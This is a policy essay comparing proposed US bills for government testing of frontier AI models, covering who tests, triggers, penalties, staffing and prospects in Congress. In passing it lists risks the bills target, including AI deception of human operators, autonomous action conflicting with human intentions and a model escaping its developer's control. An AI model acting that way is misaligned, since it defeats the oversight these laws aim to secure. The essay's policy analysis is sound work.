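Trump's voluntary scheme rests on an executive order, so a later president could end it as quickly as Trump ended Biden's. Members of both parties have proposed bills that would write AI model testing into statute instead. The bills differ on who would run the tests and what would happen to a model that did badly. None had become law by early December 2026.

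### What a statute adds to an order

A president cannot cancel an act of Congress by executive order, so an agency's legal duty to test models lasts until Congress repeals it or it expires. Congress can also require companies to hand over their models and fine those that refuse, which Biden probably could not have done under the Defense Production Act. It can authorise funding for the tests and require the agency to report to it every year.

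The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill from Joe Manchin, would have required the Secretary of Energy to run a programme to evaluate and mitigate AI risks. Under section 4(c), these included help with CBRN weapons or malware, deception of human operators, and autonomous action that conflicts with human intentions. The bill cites section 4.1(b) of the 2023 order in its findings and borrows most of the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but its duties do not depend on the order. If Congress had passed the bill in 2024, Trump's revocation of the order would have made one finding out of date and left the duty to run the programme in force.

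The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, but this was for all of section 4, which covered computing, training data and scientific models as well as the risk programme. At least eight research centres would each have received at least $30 million a year, for a total of at least $240 million. Another 10% of the money, or $240 million, would have gone to education and training. Section 4 reserved no amount for the risk programme and gave the department no right to demand a company's model. A secretary with other priorities could have met the requirement with a small office and a list of risks. The annual report to Congress on findings and spending might have exposed this, but Congress would still have had to act. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

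### What a statute does not protect

An authorisation permits spending, but Congress decides in its yearly appropriations how much money the agency gets, which may be nothing. An agency can therefore be legally required to test models without having the money to do it.

Congress can also undo what it has written into law. The Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction had a basis in law, and Congress directed the changes that appear to have closed it. Sponsors also often accept an expiry date to win votes, and then have to win votes again a few years later to renew the law.

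A legal duty also doesn't ensure that anyone competent carries it out. A president can leave a director's post empty, appoint someone who dislikes the work, or let experienced staff leave. If the agency misses a deadline, a court can sometimes order it to act, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. Suing is harder when the tests are secret, because outsiders may not know that the agency has stopped testing.

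### The American AI Security Act, step by step

The most detailed current proposal for government testing is the American AI Security Act. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would work as follows:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", together with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
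2. Before a developer first releases a covered model, or deploys it after a substantial modification, it gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA examines whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
4. The review takes up to 30 days, and the government can extend it once by another 30.
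5. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.
6. If the government does not finish in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

The first step could delay all the others. Commerce never finished its reporting rule for AI companies. A statute would still require a similar rulemaking under a new president, but a reluctant Commerce Secretary could write the rule slowly or define "covered" narrowly.

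The list of weapons omits nuclear ones, as does the description in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the bill leaves them out deliberately, its sponsors may have assumed that NNSA would continue its own tests, though no published presidential instruction now requires it to. Testing for the weapons the bill does include is also a poor fit for the NSA, whose expertise is in computers and communications. The agency would need chemists and biologists from elsewhere in government to write the questions and judge the answers.

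The deadline in the last step protects companies from an agency that never decides, but it also means that a staff shortage leads to unreviewed releases. Suppose developers submit 30 new or substantially modified models a year and each team can review one model at a time. The NSA would need at least two and a half teams working continuously if each review took 30 days, and about five if each took 60. With only two teams, some models would be released before their reviews were finished, even if every company obeyed the law. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the NSA to report each missed deadline to the intelligence committees.

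### Other testers, other triggers

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy test AI models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the arrangement as approval before a model reaches the market, with yearly updates to Congress. The department has the supercomputers and nuclear specialists for the work. But it has also been responsible for the Genesis Mission since November 2025, so under the bill it would be judging other developers' models while developing its own.

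Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act in July 2026. It would require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. A leading developer might treat the minimum fine, $36.5 million a year, as a cost of doing business.

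Warner's bill would also set up an AI risk board inside NIST. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition in Biden's 2023 order also required broad training data and tens of billions of parameters. Without those conditions, the bill could cover small models trained only on genetic sequences, which the order handled badly. But the bill also drops the word "easily", which Biden's definition had placed before "modified". With enough effort, a developer could make a great many harmless models dangerous, so the board or the courts would have to decide how much modification the definition allows.

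In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would rely mainly on private auditors. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year and, in exchange, override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares the audits to those in an Illinois law, the only one of three comparable state laws that requires outside auditors.

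In July the two sponsors introduced the draft's main safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Each very large developer would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. The auditor would judge whether the company's safety framework and protections reduce catastrophic risk enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

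This design covers models that a company uses only internally, which a review before release would miss. But an auditor can check that a company follows a sensible procedure and still not independently test what information its model can provide about nerve agents. A private auditing firm also would not automatically have access to government secrets.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests, with Klobuchar insisting that developers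 work with government experts. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

| Proposal | Tester | Risks | Trigger | Compulsory? | Consequence of failing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | Energy | CBRN, cyber, deception, loss of control | None for companies | No | None | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy | AI risks generally | Planned deployment of an advanced model | Yes | No approval to deploy | Not enacted |
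| Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act (2026) | Private auditors | Catastrophic risks | Size of the developer | Yes | Commerce can suspend the model | FRONTIER Act in committee, under revision |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (2026) | NSA | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health | Placing a frontier model on the market | Yes | Daily fines for withholding access | Introduced |
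| American AI Security Act (2026) | NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | Release or substantial modification | Yes | Developer must generally follow NSA recommendations first | In committee |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks (2026) | Disputed | Catastrophic risks | Most advanced abilities | Yes | Government can block release | No bill text as of mid-September |

Some bills focus on stopping dangerous AI systems rather than testing them. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm (Office of Representative Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress created an agency to protect the public. These bills would increase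 the need for tests, because officials would need evidence about a model to use either power well.

### A legal basis for the Commerce centre

The Great American AI Act draft would also write the Commerce testing centre into law. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its regular budget. The centre would evaluate AI systems, monitor progress and develop voluntary standards. On 18 June Obernolte and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). It would establish a centre for AI research, development and evaluation by amending the 2020 law that NIST's AI work is already based on.

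In 2024, before either of these bills, five senators proposed one that also lapsed. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to deal with CBRN and cyber threats from future frontier models, according to the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

A law establishing the centre would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing it or giving it an entirely different job. That alone would not have prevented the two directors' departures or the halt in publication in 2026. To prevent such events, Congress would also have to specify how long a director serves, who can dismiss them and what the centre must publish, and these provisions would protect the centre's independence more than the clause establishing it.

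### The case for compulsory testing

The argument for making companies submit their models has four premises:

1. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability before a model's release.
2. For some dangers, a good test requires secrets that only the government has.
3. Some developers will refuse a voluntary test or allow too little time for it.
4. After release, the damage may be impossible to undo.

The first premise holds better for cyber attacks than for biological weapons. Evaluators can watch a model break into a simulated network, but its scores on test questions are a poor guide to what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted by Biometric Update, thinks testing before deployment is important "but it is not enough", and also wants developers to report harmful incidents after deployment. His view is a reason to add to a testing law rather than reject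 one. The FRONTIER Act would require such incident reports.

Gottheimer relies on the second premise when he argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His argument clearly holds for nuclear weapons but is weaker for biology, where outside groups such as SecureBio already write demanding tests. Even where it holds, it shows only that the government should do the testing, not that a law must require it. Anthropic gave NNSA access to Claude without any such law.

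The case for compulsion therefore depends heavily on the third premise. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Representative Gottheimer complains that the 2026 order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". At least five leading developers have agreements with the Commerce centre, which defenders of the order can cite, but those agreements show only that companies cooperate while it suits them. Developers that are in financial trouble, or that suspect their model will do badly, have the strongest reason to stay away, and theirs are the models officials most need to see. A legal duty would also let testers insist on enough time, which the centre cannot do now.

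The fourth premise is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. A mandatory review that covered American open models would therefore prevent more lasting harm than one limited to online services. The voluntary framework excludes these open models.

But a US law would not stop a developer in Beijing from publishing its weights. Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. That may protect federal agencies from backdoors, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading Kimi K3. If Congress reviewed only American open models, attackers could switch to Chinese ones of similar ability. The review would still be worthwhile when an American model was clearly ahead, because it would delay widespread access to that model's abilities.

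### The case for voluntary testing

Supporters of voluntary testing usually argue first that mandatory testing would cause delay. A 60-day review is long for this field. AISI found that the best models' cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate it would grow by about a third during the review. People who defend computer networks would also have to wait for a tool that could find flaws in them.

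The growth figure overstates the harm, because a review delays a model's release, not its development. The company can keep training the next model while the NSA examines this one. Congress could also let hospitals, banks and software companies use a model for defence during the review. The delay would do the most harm if the NSA treated every small update as a "substantial modification", so the definition of that phrase matters more than the number of days.

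Opponents of regulation also warn that it would help China. FedScoop quotes Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the Great American AI Act draft, as saying that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. Her complaint is about conflicting state rules, and the draft she supports includes compulsory audits. The broader argument is more serious. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months in cyber ability, so a two-month delay would use up a third to a half of an American model's lead over models anyone can download. American companies might lose customers, but the United States would not lose the ability, since the NSA and the developer would both have the model throughout the delay.

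Both systems are at risk of capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, so a compulsory scheme may protect them from smaller rivals. They can also help write the law. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let officials block a model only to prevent an imminent disaster, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which summarises a Politico report. To qualify, the disaster would have to cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. It would also have to come from a cyber attack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, so chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons would not count.

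Only a federal judge could order the suspension, and no other agency could halt a model on its own. That would probably have prevented the administration from using export controls to suspend Anthropic's own models in June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the company would be subject to the law it drafted. Anthropic calls its policies "sensible". Requiring officials to convince a judge is a reasonable protection against their punishing a company for political reasons, but the high threshold also suits a developer that wants to avoid interruptions.

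Voluntary testing has a similar problem, since the company decides which model to submit and can leave if it dislikes the tester. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator could still lose next year's contract by being too strict. A government tester doesn't face that risk, although the NSA may want the models for its own operations.

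Staffing is the hardest problem for a compulsory scheme. The Commerce centre already has fewer than a third of AISI's staff. Under a voluntary programme, a small staff can test only the few models they find most worrying, but under a compulsory one they have to test every model the law covers. If developers need approval before release, the backlog could delay harmless models for months. Gottheimer's bill would instead let developers go ahead when the deadline passes, so dangerous models could be released before testing is finished.

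This is a strong argument for delaying a compulsory scheme until the testers are ready, but not for rejecting one altogether. Congress could apply the duty first to the few most capable models and make it depend on an appropriation. There are signs that Congress will fund related work. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in 2027, $77 million more than the year before, including over $60 million for hiring in critical positions. The proposal also includes at least $5 million for AI-assisted security testing, but that would help agencies protect their own systems rather than measure what a company's new model can do.

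### Prospects in the new Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse then. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced theirs with only 54 days left. Congress often uses the annual defence authorisation bill to pass other measures late in a session, but the main AI push that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes for this year's bill concerns chip exports.

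Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Lau and colleagues report, citing Politico, that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte. The rewrite would remove the feature most Democrats disliked, but also the reason many companies and Republicans had for accepting federal audits.

She will still need some of them. With 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats are four short of the 60 votes normally required to end debate. Trump could also veto a compulsory scheme, since his administration prefers a voluntary one. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Democrats would need at least 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives to reach those totals. A law that funds the Commerce centre and gives it a legal basis therefore has a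 better chance in the next two years than one that makes companies submit their models.
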